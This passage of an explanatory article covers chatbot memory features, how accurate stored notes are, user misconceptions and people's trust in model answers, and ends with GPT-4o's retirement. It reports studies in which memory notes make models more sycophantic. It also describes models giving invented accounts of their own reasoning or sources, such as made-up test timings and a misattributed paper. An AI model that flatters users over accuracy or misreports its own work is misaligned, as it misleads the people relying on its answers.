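The user can check the remark about the kitchen by scrolling up, and the statement about yeast in any good baking book. Like the steps about carrying, the statement about yeast supports the answer it comes with, whether or not it played any part in producing that answer. The remark about the kitchen and the statement about yeast deserve the most trust because they don't depend on the model's knowledge of itself.

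"I learned this from baking books" is probably true in a general way, though the model can't identify which ones. If it names a particular book, the user should check that the book exists and contains the advice, because the title may be as unreliable as the paper the model attributed to Karpathy.

The claim to have compared several rising times deserves the least trust. Like the remark about carrying, it describes a process inside the network, and people who give advice often say such things. If the model wrote out a comparison before answering, the user can at least read it, but the model may have chosen the answer first and worked backwards.

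Models have some internal signal of what they can and can't answer, and the doubt about rye may reflect it. But that signal partly tracks how familiar a subject is, and rye bread is familiar, so an answer without any stated doubt could still be wrong.

Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" only produces another self-report. It is more useful to ask for a source and open it, or to ask the question again in a new chat without mentioning the first answer. If the answer changes, that is a good reason to look elsewhere, though getting the same answer twice doesn't prove it is right.

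Researchers are also trying to find out what happens inside the network without relying on the model's account of itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The system's descriptions also need checking, and someone asking a chatbot about bread doesn't have such a system.

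A good explanation isn't evidence of skill either. A model may describe carrying correctly and still get a long sum wrong, and Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly by a method it didn't describe. You can find out whether a chatbot can add by giving it sums with known answers.

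## What ChatGPT and Claude keep between conversations

If a chatbot says, "You told me last week that your deadline had moved," there may well be a record to check that against, which the user didn't have when Claude described how it had added two numbers. ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini all now have memory features, so such a remark can be accurate even though the model itself retains nothing between conversations.

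### From a few notes to memory by default

OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* announced on February 13, 2024 a test of the memory feature with a small share of users. The feature launched more widely in April and was available to free users by September. In one of OpenAI's examples, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a jellyfish in a party hat for the child's birthday card.

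ChatGPT's memory was a list of short notes, which users could read and delete. Willison (2024) showed in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that the system prompt described a tool called "bio". According to the prompt, anything the model sent to this tool would appear in its context in future conversations.

OpenAI later compared this version to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. On April 10, 2025, it began letting ChatGPT draw on all the past chats of paying users who hadn't opted out of memory. Free users got a lighter version in June. Software now went through old chats in the background and had the model write up what seemed useful, a process OpenAI calls "dreaming". OpenAI's *Dreaming* introduced a stronger version in June 2026, cheap enough to offer to free users as well. By October 2026, ChatGPT's improved memory was a continually updated summary, and some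 users could switch back to the old list.

In August 2025, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, some paying customers became able to ask Claude to search their past chats. Anthropic then added a memory summary, which came to Team plans that September, to individual subscribers from late October, and to free users on March 2, 2026. Claude rewrote this summary daily until July 2026, when Anthropic replaced it with separate entries that Claude reads and updates during a conversation. Since August 2026, users have been able to edit or delete each entry.

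Google's version has a similar history. In *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*, Citron (2025) announced in February that Gemini could recall earlier chats for subscribers. That August, 9to5Google (2025) reported a new setting for past chats that was on by default, initially in selected countries. Free users outside Europe began to get the feature in February 2026, according to 9to5Google (2026). Google has also launched it in the UK, where it is again on by default, according to Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*.

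Claude's memory is on by default for individual users too. In companies that use Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, it stays off until an owner turns it on.

### A profile in every chat

In one design, the software inserts a profile of the user into every new chat. A model summarises the user's old conversations in the background, and the software places the summary in the context window ahead of the user's first message. The model that answers the chat reads both before it replies. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents the resulting prompt as *p* = [*M* ‖ *q*], where *M* is the stored notes, *q* is the user's question and the bars join the two texts in that order.

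In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) got ChatGPT to print the profile it held on him. The profile recorded that he lived in Half Moon Bay, California, was fond of pelicans and had experimented with prickly pear syrup. It listed him as active on two days in the last one day, and rated 9 of his last 121 messages as "bad interaction quality". It also included his phone model and the average length of his messages.

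He had already noticed the profile's effects. He had given ChatGPT a photo of his dog and asked it to dress her in a pelican costume, and the picture came back with a large sign in the background reading "Half Moon Bay". When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that he had mentioned being there before. This was ChatGPT's own account of its behavior, but the profile supports it.

He had also been testing how well o3 could guess where a photo was taken, and gave it a picture of his own neighbourhood. Then he realised that the model could tell where he lived from his earlier chats, so he had to start the experiment again. Anyone watching the first attempt could have mistaken the model's stored information about him for skill at locating photos.

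### Notes and a visible search

In the other design, text from earlier chats enters the context window only when the model retrieves it. Willison's *Claude Memory* described this design in September 2025. Claude had two tools, one that searched old conversations for a topic and one that fetched the most recent ones. If the user asked, "What did we decide about the grant report?", the model wrote a search request, the software returned passages from the old chats, and the model read them before replying. The search appeared in the conversation as a tool call, so the user could see when Claude had looked something up.

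The passages came directly from the chats rather than from a summary. Willison preferred this design because he could see what went into the context window. The drawback is that the model retrieves past details only if something in the request prompts it to search. If he had asked this version of Claude for a dog in a pelican costume, it would probably not have searched, so it would not have had his location.

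The two designs have since become more similar. Claude now has both saved entries and search, though only paying users get search. ChatGPT doesn't go through a user's history for every reply, and it may list the chats, notes or files it drew on under "Sources". OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says this list may not show everything that shaped the reply. Gemini has a similar label, "Your saved info", which Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* says sometimes appears by mistake.

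### A deadline moves

Anthropic's help page *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* says, "Mention that a deadline moved, and your next conversation already knows." By that description, if someone tells Claude on Monday that their grant report is now due on the 28th instead of the 14th, and opens a new chat on Thursday to plan the rest of the month, Claude would already have the new date.

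| Moment | Where the new date is | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The user mentions it on Monday | In the context window of Monday's chat | The user says it "might" move |
| Claude saves an entry | In Monday's chat and in a stored entry | Claude saves nothing, or records "might" as "has" |
| Tuesday and Wednesday | In the stored entry and the saved transcript | The date changes again and nobody tells Claude |
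| Thursday's chat begins | In the new context window, once Claude reads the entry | Claude doesn't read it, or an older entry still gives the 14th |
| Claude replies, "Since your report is due on the 28th..." | In the reply | The user assumes that Claude has checked |

On Tuesday and Wednesday the date exists only as text on Anthropic's servers. To use it on Thursday, Claude has to read the entry, just as the model in the bread conversation had to reread the remark about the cold kitchen.

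If Claude had saved no entry, a subscriber could still ask it to search past conversations for the grant report. The search could find the user's exact words from Monday, including "might" if the user had written it. An entry is more convenient because nobody has to ask for a search, but it contains Claude's interpretation of what the user said.

This process would not reveal that the funder had moved the date again on Wednesday. OpenAI's newer system can revise a note when time passes, for example from "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026", because the date is in the note. But background processing cannot account for an email the software has never received.

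### What Claude leaves out, and what outlasts a chat

According to the help page, Claude saves everyday details such as the user's job and projects, the people and places in their life, and how they like replies written. By default, it doesn't save sensitive subjects, including health, ethnicity, religion, politics and gender identity. Users can turn these on, for example to avoid explaining a health condition in every chat, and a notice then appears each time Claude saves one. Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* reports the company's reasoning that some people will find it useful for Claude to remember what others consider sensitive.

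Claude never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks it to. It also saves nothing from an "incognito" chat.

Claude keeps the entries it made from a chat even after the user deletes that chat. Under the older daily summary, deleting a chat also removed its information from memory. ChatGPT's saved notes also remain after their chats are deleted. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a detail completely to delete the note, the chat where they first mentioned it, and any other source that contains it, including files and connected apps. A button labelled "Don't mention this again" only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the subject up.

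This matters for accuracy as well as privacy. If the user deletes Monday's chat, the entry about the 28th remains, but nobody can check it against what the user wrote.

The same help page says that memory turns Claude from a "stateless chat interface into a knowledgeable collaborator that builds understanding over time". It is fair to say that Claude as a whole product is no longer stateless, since the app now carries information from one chat to the next. The model itself is still stateless, and if the user pauses memory, it starts the next chat without the entries. The app builds up a set of notes over time, which may or may not amount to a better understanding of the user.

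*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) rejects two common beliefs: that a chatbot learns from its chats and remembers the user, and that it remembers nothing. It suggests that people ask where a piece of information is stored and under what policy the company reuses it, rather than whether the model remembers them.

### How accurate are the notes?

For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), Dash, Wu and colleagues asked ChatGPT users to request their data under European privacy law and donate it. The data from 65 people contained 2,050 saved notes. ChatGPT had saved 96% of them without an explicit request to remember or forget something.

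The researchers call 84% of the notes directly grounded in what users wrote. That figure is based on how many of a note's words also appear anywhere in the user's history, and a long history makes matches more likely. The overlap was 47% when only the message that prompted the note was counted.

They got more informative results by having GPT-4o judge whether each note followed from the user's history.

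| GPT-4o's verdict | Share of notes |
|---|---|
| Directly stated, paraphrased or summarised | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

The true share of invented notes is probably below 4%, because some of the unsupported ones came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. Weakly supported notes are a more common problem. When one user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." That is a sensible guess, but the user may have been making a playlist for someone else, and the note doesn't indicate that it was a guess.

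Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT was not supposed to save sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asked. Yet GPT-4o, used to label the saved notes, found health information in those of 35% of participants. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' own labels for personal data only 74% of the time, but labelling errors alone can't easily explain the gap between policy and practice. The study covers the older saved notes, not the newer summaries, which may be better or worse.

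Notes can also start out correct and become wrong. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for dinner recommendations while in Singapore. After the trip, the user asks what is still open for take-out tonight, and ChatGPT replies that it is 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and suggests McDonald's. OpenAI reports that the 2026 version does substantially better on questions whose right answer changes over time.

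### Notes in the wrong place

An accurate note can still make an answer worse. Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on questions for which some of the user's stored notes were irrelevant, and used a language model to judge whether those notes had distorted the reply. The median failure rate was 53%, and it was 97% when the notes contained a belief or personal attribute that shouldn't have affected the answer.

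The researchers got these rates by having software search for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail, keep the ones that worked best, and confirm them on other models. The results show that the weakness is widespread, but not how often a user would run into it in everyday use. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on both tests, while Claude Opus 4.5 was best at using relevant notes.

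*OP-Bench* (2026) found that more sophisticated memory systems tended to make models' excessive personalisation worse. Replies were also more agreeable and deferential with memory on. The models were instructed to act as the user's friend and to make their replies personal and engaging, which may have contributed.

### Why notes can make a chatbot more agreeable

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it favours agreeing with the user over being right. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model is more sycophantic when it reads notes from a conversation than when it reads the conversation itself. They generated short conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception, then asked the model a related multiple-choice question. Before answering, the model read either the whole conversation or only the notes that one of three commercial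 memory systems had made from it. Developers add these systems to their own chatbots, so the results don't directly measure ChatGPT's or Claude's memory.

The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the wrong answer the user favoured, counting only questions it had answered correctly with no conversation or notes.

| What GPT-5.2 read first | Moral questions | Science and medicine |
|---|---|---|
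| The whole conversation | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Notes made by Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Notes made by MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Notes made by Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

With Mem0's notes, GPT-5.2 got 55.7% of the moral questions right, where guessing would have got 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with Mem0's notes. The effect was far smaller on science. This may be because a model treats a note about someone's values as a preference to respect, but the experiment didn't test this.

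The researchers mainly blame how the systems write notes. A system that saves short snippets of what the user said keeps the misconception and loses the assistant's correction. When the assistant in the original conversation pushed back instead of being supportive, the rate for moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep but hardly changed with Mem0 (43.7% to 42.1%). If the user then accepted the correction, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%, presumably because the correction was now in the user's words.

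A 2025 analysis of ChatGPT's memory found that its record of recent conversations included the user's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Willison found this reassuring because bad reasoning from the model would not carry over into a new chat. However, the record would also leave out any good corrections the model had made.

Notes don't always have this effect. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then had several models give personal advice with and without a profile drawn from each student's chats. A language model judged whether the advice was too agreeable. The profile raised the rate of overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Since some models read a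 profile without becoming significantly more agreeable, developers can probably reduce the problem without removing memory.

### What users think is stored

People have both overestimated and underestimated what chatbots remember. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined real chats about code and found users referring to earlier sessions that the model had no access to. One user asked to be reminded of an earlier system message, and the model replied that it retained nothing between interactions. Another insisted they had already supplied a script.

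Some participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) believed that a chatbot's memory lasts only within one chat window. Others thought memory was part of the training data, and many admitted that they didn't understand it. Some in the first group would open a new chat to get rid of a faulty instruction. This works if memory is off, but if it's on, the new chat may begin with a note about that instruction.

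These beliefs are hard to correct because the right answer changes with the product, the plan, the settings and the date. In 2024, Willison corrected the belief that ChatGPT remembers whatever people tell it. A year later, he noted that this had become much closer to the truth for paying users. Checking the settings helps, but OpenAI warns that the summary it shows users can omit details that ChatGPT may still use.

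### Remembering, or reading a file?

There is a good case for calling this real memory. Something a user said in March can change what ChatGPT writes in May without anyone repeating it. The system selects what to keep, condenses it and revises it later. Human memory does the same, with plenty of errors. The chatbot's information is stored as text outside the model, but the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that even a notebook can be part of someone's memory. Their example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up a museum's address in the notebook he always carries. If Otto remembers where the museum is, then it is a much weaker objection that a chatbot's notes are only text.

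The case against is that the notes work just as well for a model that took no part in the original conversation. Anthropic lets people import memories from other companies' chatbots, so Claude could write "you mentioned that your deadline moved" about something the user told ChatGPT. Users can also edit entries. If someone changed the date from the 28th to the 5th, Claude would use the new date, because it would have no recollection of its own to check it against. Similarly, a doctor who has read a new patient's file knows about an earlier knee operation but doesn't remember it, and if the file names the wrong knee, she will repeat the mistake.

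Bensal and colleagues' results fit the comparison with a file. Their models answered very differently when given a full conversation than when given notes on the same conversation. The earlier chat affected the answers only through the text that reached the model.

So it seems reasonable to say that the product has a memory, and that the model writing any particular reply is reading a file. Whether the model and its notes together make up one lasting entity is a separate question. "I remember you telling me about the deadline" is partly right, because the user did say it and the system kept it, but the wording suggests a recollection for which there is no evidence. "My notes say your report is due on the 28th" would be more accurate, and might prompt the user to check the date.

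### Does anything reach the weights?

As of December 2026, no widely used assistant is known to learn from its users by adjusting its weights as they talk, though this is possible in principle. *Six misconceptions* describes the weights as frozen during ordinary use, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all describe their memory features as using stored chats, notes and summaries.

Notes have practical advantages over changes to the weights. Users share a model's weights, so a company that stored memories there would have to keep separate adjustments for each user or risk one person's deadline appearing in another person's answers. Users can also read, correct and delete notes, while nobody can reliably find and remove a single fact from a model's weights.

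Past conversations can also affect a chatbot's answers more slowly, through training. Unless the owner of a personal ChatGPT account has opted out, OpenAI may use their chats, and now also the information in ChatGPT's memory, to improve its models.

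## Experiments on what people think a model knows

A user who doubts a deadline in Claude's memory can open the saved entry. But most of what a chatbot writes comes from its weights, which nobody can open to check a fact, so people tend to judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how well people do this.

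The researchers recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States. Each participant read a language model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some participants saw multiple-choice questions, from high-school to professional level, that GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 had answered. The others saw trivia questions that GPT-4o mini had answered.

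Participants never saw the model's confidence, which the researchers read from the probabilities it gave to possible next tokens. For a multiple-choice question, they compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. For a trivia question, they showed the model its answer, asked whether it was true or false, and read the probability of "true". In an invented example in the paper, the model gives its answer a probability of 46%, while someone who has read the explanation gives it 95%.

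### Ten answers about bread

People can misjudge how many of a chatbot's answers are right, and they can also misjudge which ones are right. Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions about bread and gets six right, and three readers estimate the chance that each answer is correct.

| Reader | Estimate for the six right answers | Estimate for the four wrong answers | Calibration error | Discrimination |
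|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% each | 90% each | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 60% each | 60% each | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chloe | 90% each | 70% each | 0.34 | 1 |

The calibration error is calculated by grouping answers that received similar estimates and comparing each group's average estimate with the share that were right. Ana expected 90% of the answers to be right and 60% were, so her error is 0.30. Chloe's estimates were 10 points too low on six answers and 70 points too high on four, so her average error over the ten answers is 0.34.

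Discrimination is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one got the higher estimate. A tie counts as half. Chloe ranked all 24 pairs correctly and scores 1, while Ana and Ben have only ties and score 0.5, the same as guessing.

Ben is perfectly calibrated but doesn't know which four answers to discard. Chloe would know which answers to look up first, even though she trusts the chatbot too much.

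### What readers believed

The table gives the calibration error (lower is better) and discrimination score (higher is better) for Steyvers and colleagues' participants and for the models' own confidence.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error of the model's own confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Calibration error of people reading ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
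| Calibration error of people when the wording matched the model's confidence | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination of the model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination of people reading ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination of people when the wording matched the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Readers given ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their score of 0.59 is like getting about 14 of the 24 pairs right in the bread example, when they would get 12 by guessing and 18 or 19 by using the models' own confidence. Readers of the multiple-choice answers also rated them much too highly. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at judging answers on it.

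The overestimate is probably smaller in everyday use. The researchers wanted questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so they included many hard ones. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample, so someone used to ordinary trivia would expect too much of it. The choice of questions can't explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the model's own confidence separated the two much better on the same questions.

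In a second experiment, the researchers varied GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third kind gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People trusted the same answer more when its explanation was longer, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Average discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence, which is no real difference.

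The researchers also had the models write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure, regardless of their actual confidence. These phrases influenced readers, and "I am not sure" lowered their estimates for all three models. To test the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the ratings where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched confidence up to 65%, and "sure" matched confidence above 75%. Both scores improved for every model, as the table shows.

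The researchers picked the cut-offs that worked best on these same ratings, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should. But averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, discrimination was still 0.65, compared with 0.59 for ordinary explanations. Models have some internal signal of what they can answer, and a plain phrase seems able to convey part of it to readers.

The participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, but judging the model more accurately didn't improve their answers. They mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model, and chose its answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look it up.

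### Are newer models better?

All three models are now old, and newer ones are often better at stating how sure they are. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 had a calibration error of 0.17 and the later Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.07, close to the 0.05 of the only human tester. One person's result doesn't establish how people in general would do.

Models are still overconfident on harder questions. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) reports that all eight models it tested on a demanding benchmark were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated, overestimated its accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and the worst model by nearly 60. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), recent models from six developers stated at least 80% confidence in 120 of 167 wrong answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged 98.5% on one group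 of 123 answers, 83% of which were correct.

Good calibration also leaves Ben's problem unsolved. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding the answers it is least sure of, the model would also have to withhold more than half of its right answers.

These papers test confidence figures, which chatbots rarely include in an ordinary reply. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied how people judge a newer model from its explanations. They used DeepSeek R1, which shows users its full reasoning, and gave high-school graduates eight maths and science problems from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but not to solve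 most of the problems. Half of the model's answers were right, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

There were 25 people in each of five groups. The last column of the table follows from the accuracy figures in the paper.

| What participants saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% |
| An explanation arguing that it was right | 75% | 58% |
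| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues call the full reasoning and the one-sided explanation persuasive but not informative. That is slightly harsh, since both raised acceptance of right answers more than acceptance of wrong ones. But people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Only arguments for and against made people accept more of the right answers and clearly fewer of the wrong ones. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

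A smaller study found a similar result. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Reading its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%.

### Why detail is convincing

When people speak easily and in detail about something, that is a fairly good sign that they have experienced it. Someone who can describe how an under-risen loaf tears has probably baked a few, and a person who is bluffing tends to hesitate or become vague. A language model produces a precise sentence as easily as a vague one, whether or not it has the facts. For example, o3 needed only a few more tokens to add timings to its invented prime number test.

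People infer what someone knows from the little they have seen of that person. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is fussy about grammar and so presumably writes good sentences. Economists and computer scientists at Harvard and MIT found that people make the same kind of inference about language models. These inferences are less reliable for models, because a model can explain perfectly how to carry digits in addition and still get a long sum wrong.

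Ease of reading may have a similar effect. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study in which people missed false information more often in tweets written by AI than in those written by people. One explanation the paper mentions is that AI text is quicker to read, and readers mistake this for a sign of accuracy.

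Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations sound more certain than its probabilities warrant. Raters in post-training tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so models learn to write them. And once a model has given an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. They didn't test either idea.

### The ELIZA effect

People credited computers with understanding long before language models existed. In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's sentences into questions. Weizenbaum observed that users often believed the program was human, or at least treated it as if it were (recounted in Okada, 2024, *A Conversation Analysis of Interactions between Users and a Language Model*).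 In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he describes how his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room.

The tendency to read understanding into a program's text is now called the ELIZA effect. Weizenbaum had suggested an explanation in his 1966 paper on ELIZA. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies, "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the psychiatrist has some purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and so credited the program with knowledge it lacked.

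ELIZA had no information about boats, so it had to keep asking questions. A current chatbot can discuss boats at length, and much of what it writes will be true, so users are partly right to assume that its answers draw on knowledge. This makes it harder for them to notice when an answer doesn't, especially if the wording also suggests a person with a past.

### What people think happens inside

Many people misunderstand where a chatbot's answers come from. The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked people what a tool like ChatGPT does when someone asks it a question. About 45% thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses.

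*How do people think AI works?* (2026) reports on how people believe AI learned to write. Only 39% chose the best answer, that it had read huge amounts of text. A third thought programmers had written rules for it, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Graduates and frequent users did better.

The belief that ChatGPT looks up answers in a database matters because it makes a detailed answer look like good evidence. If ChatGPT were reading from a record, an exact date or page number would suggest the record exists, a mistake would mean somebody had entered it wrongly, and made-up details would be hard to explain. The belief is partly right, since many chatbots now search the web or retrieve stored documents, but a user who holds it may not think to check whether a search took place.

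YouGov found in April 2026 that 34% of Americans, and 41% of daily AI users, knew that "LLM" stands for "large language model". This is much weaker evidence of a misunderstanding because, as Taylor Lorenz points out in YouGov's discussion of the result, people can use such a tool and understand its purpose without knowing the abbreviation.

People's messages to chatbots also show what they assume, without a pollster asking. Okada collected 58 conversations between non-expert users and GPT-3.5 in late 2023 and early 2024. One user opened with "hello again" and wrote, "i am still working on my cover letter". The words "again" and "still" only make sense if the chatbot was there last time. GPT-3.5 kept nothing between these conversations, but its replies did not correct the user.

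Only three of the 58 conversations referred back to anything earlier, and in some of those the user may have been testing the system. More often, in 14 conversations, users assumed that the model shared their time or place. They asked about the traffic on a motorway "right now" or where the Walmart was, although the model had neither a live feed nor their location. In a sample of the same size from a site that attracts more expert users, people made such assumptions about time or place in three conversations.

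The chatbot's wording sometimes encouraged these beliefs. When a user pointed out that a bagel shop it had recommended was closed, it answered, "Thank you for bringing this to my attention." A person who said that would presumably stop recommending the shop, but the model could use the correction only for the rest of that chat.

Okada explains such messages with an idea from the psychologist Herbert Clark. People in conversation keep track of what they think they both know, and update it as they talk. Users do this with a chatbot too, so they come to assume shared knowledge that the system may not have.

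### Do warnings help?

The simplest remedy is the warning ChatGPT shows its users: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Spearing and colleagues tested it on American adults who read a one-sided article, written by ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics. The warning did not change how much they trusted AI-generated information or how much the article influenced their reasoning.

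A fuller warning of 174 words explained that AI systems can repeat human biases and make things up. It lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. In a second experiment, a correction of the article's claims did reduce its influence, but only the correction and the fuller warning together eliminated it.

The bread example helps explain why a general warning can achieve so little. If it persuaded Ana to lower all her estimates from 90% to 60%, her calibration error would fall to zero, but she still couldn't tell which four answers were wrong. She would need information about each answer, such as a correction or a phrase that reflects the model's real confidence.

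Telling people to be sceptical has much the same limits. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, some people were told to stay sceptical and check each piece of AI advice, while others received only information. The instruction helped in one of four experiments. Training may not be enough either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients. Those who received suggestions with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received sound ones.

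Expressions of doubt have worked better, but their effect may depend on the wording. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, most of them in Europe, 15 short exchanges about symptoms such as chest pain and heartburn. Participants generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative, and disclaimers had mixed effects on whether they would seek a second opinion. This seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues' results, but the explanations in that study opened with "I am not sure that the answer is...", which is hard to miss. Denecke and Gabarron also didn't vary tone, accuracy and disclaimers independently, so their survey can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

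Marking doubtful passages can backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marks that showed uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find errors. Perhaps people assumed the unmarked words had been checked. Marks that showed uncertainty about the relations between statements led people to click fewer links and search the web less.

Sources let people check an answer against something outside the model. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites evidence that access to sources can help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when they barely support the claim. If readers see a link but don't open it, it can only make the answer seem more careful.

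### Trusting a model too little

Not everyone believes what a chatbot tells them. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*, about half of the Americans who have seen these summaries trust them at least somewhat. Distrust can lead people to reject right answers. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the answer rejected 39% of the right ones, and those who read the full reasoning still rejected 24%.

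Medical students in Turkey gave ChatGPT's advice little weight even without a warning. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, had 186 students choose between two diagnoses in each of three cases, then showed them an argument, attributed to ChatGPT, for the diagnosis they had not chosen. Students changed their minds 15.3% of the time without ChatGPT's standard warning and 15.9% with it. They scored 0.15 on a scale from 0 (ignoring advice) to 1 (adopting it fully), which is half the average in earlier studies of how people take advice.

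The researchers conclude that the students gave the advice too little weight, and that the warning may have failed because the students' trust was already so low. But the researchers had written the cases to fit both diagnoses, so a student who kept the original choice wasn't necessarily making a mistake. The study is better evidence that people can be hard to persuade than that these students should have followed the advice.

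*The Decision to Verify* (2026) argues that relying on AI too little can do as much harm as relying on it too much, but is less studied. Denecke and Gabarron's survey contains an example of each. More than a third of participants agreed that wrong advice about a headache with disturbed vision was accurate, and almost 30% disagreed that correct advice about a child with a high fever was accurate. The researchers labelled the advice themselves, without a clinician. If their labels are sound, a warning that made everyone more cautious about the advice would have helped with the headache but made matters worse for the child.

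## The retirement of GPT-4o and what its users had been talking to

The people in those experiments judged a chatbot on a few answers. Some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o had talked to it almost daily for more than a year, and they mourned when the company retired it.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and it became ChatGPT's default model. On August 7, 2025, GPT-5 replaced it, and most users lost access without notice. Protests began within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. On January 29, 2026, the company announced a second retirement, and on February 13 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, though some business customers kept it inside custom chatbots until April 3. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) counts 641 days from launch to retirement, 451 of them as the default.

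OpenAI (2026) said it retired GPT-4o because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and because newer models had better personalities and let people adjust their warmth. The 0.1% understates how many people wanted the model, since free users couldn't choose it. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, according to Small (2026), and one woman told the BBC that she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry. Small adds that OpenAI faced several wrongful death lawsuits that mention GPT-4o, which critics had called dangerously sycophantic.

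### Changed or replaced?

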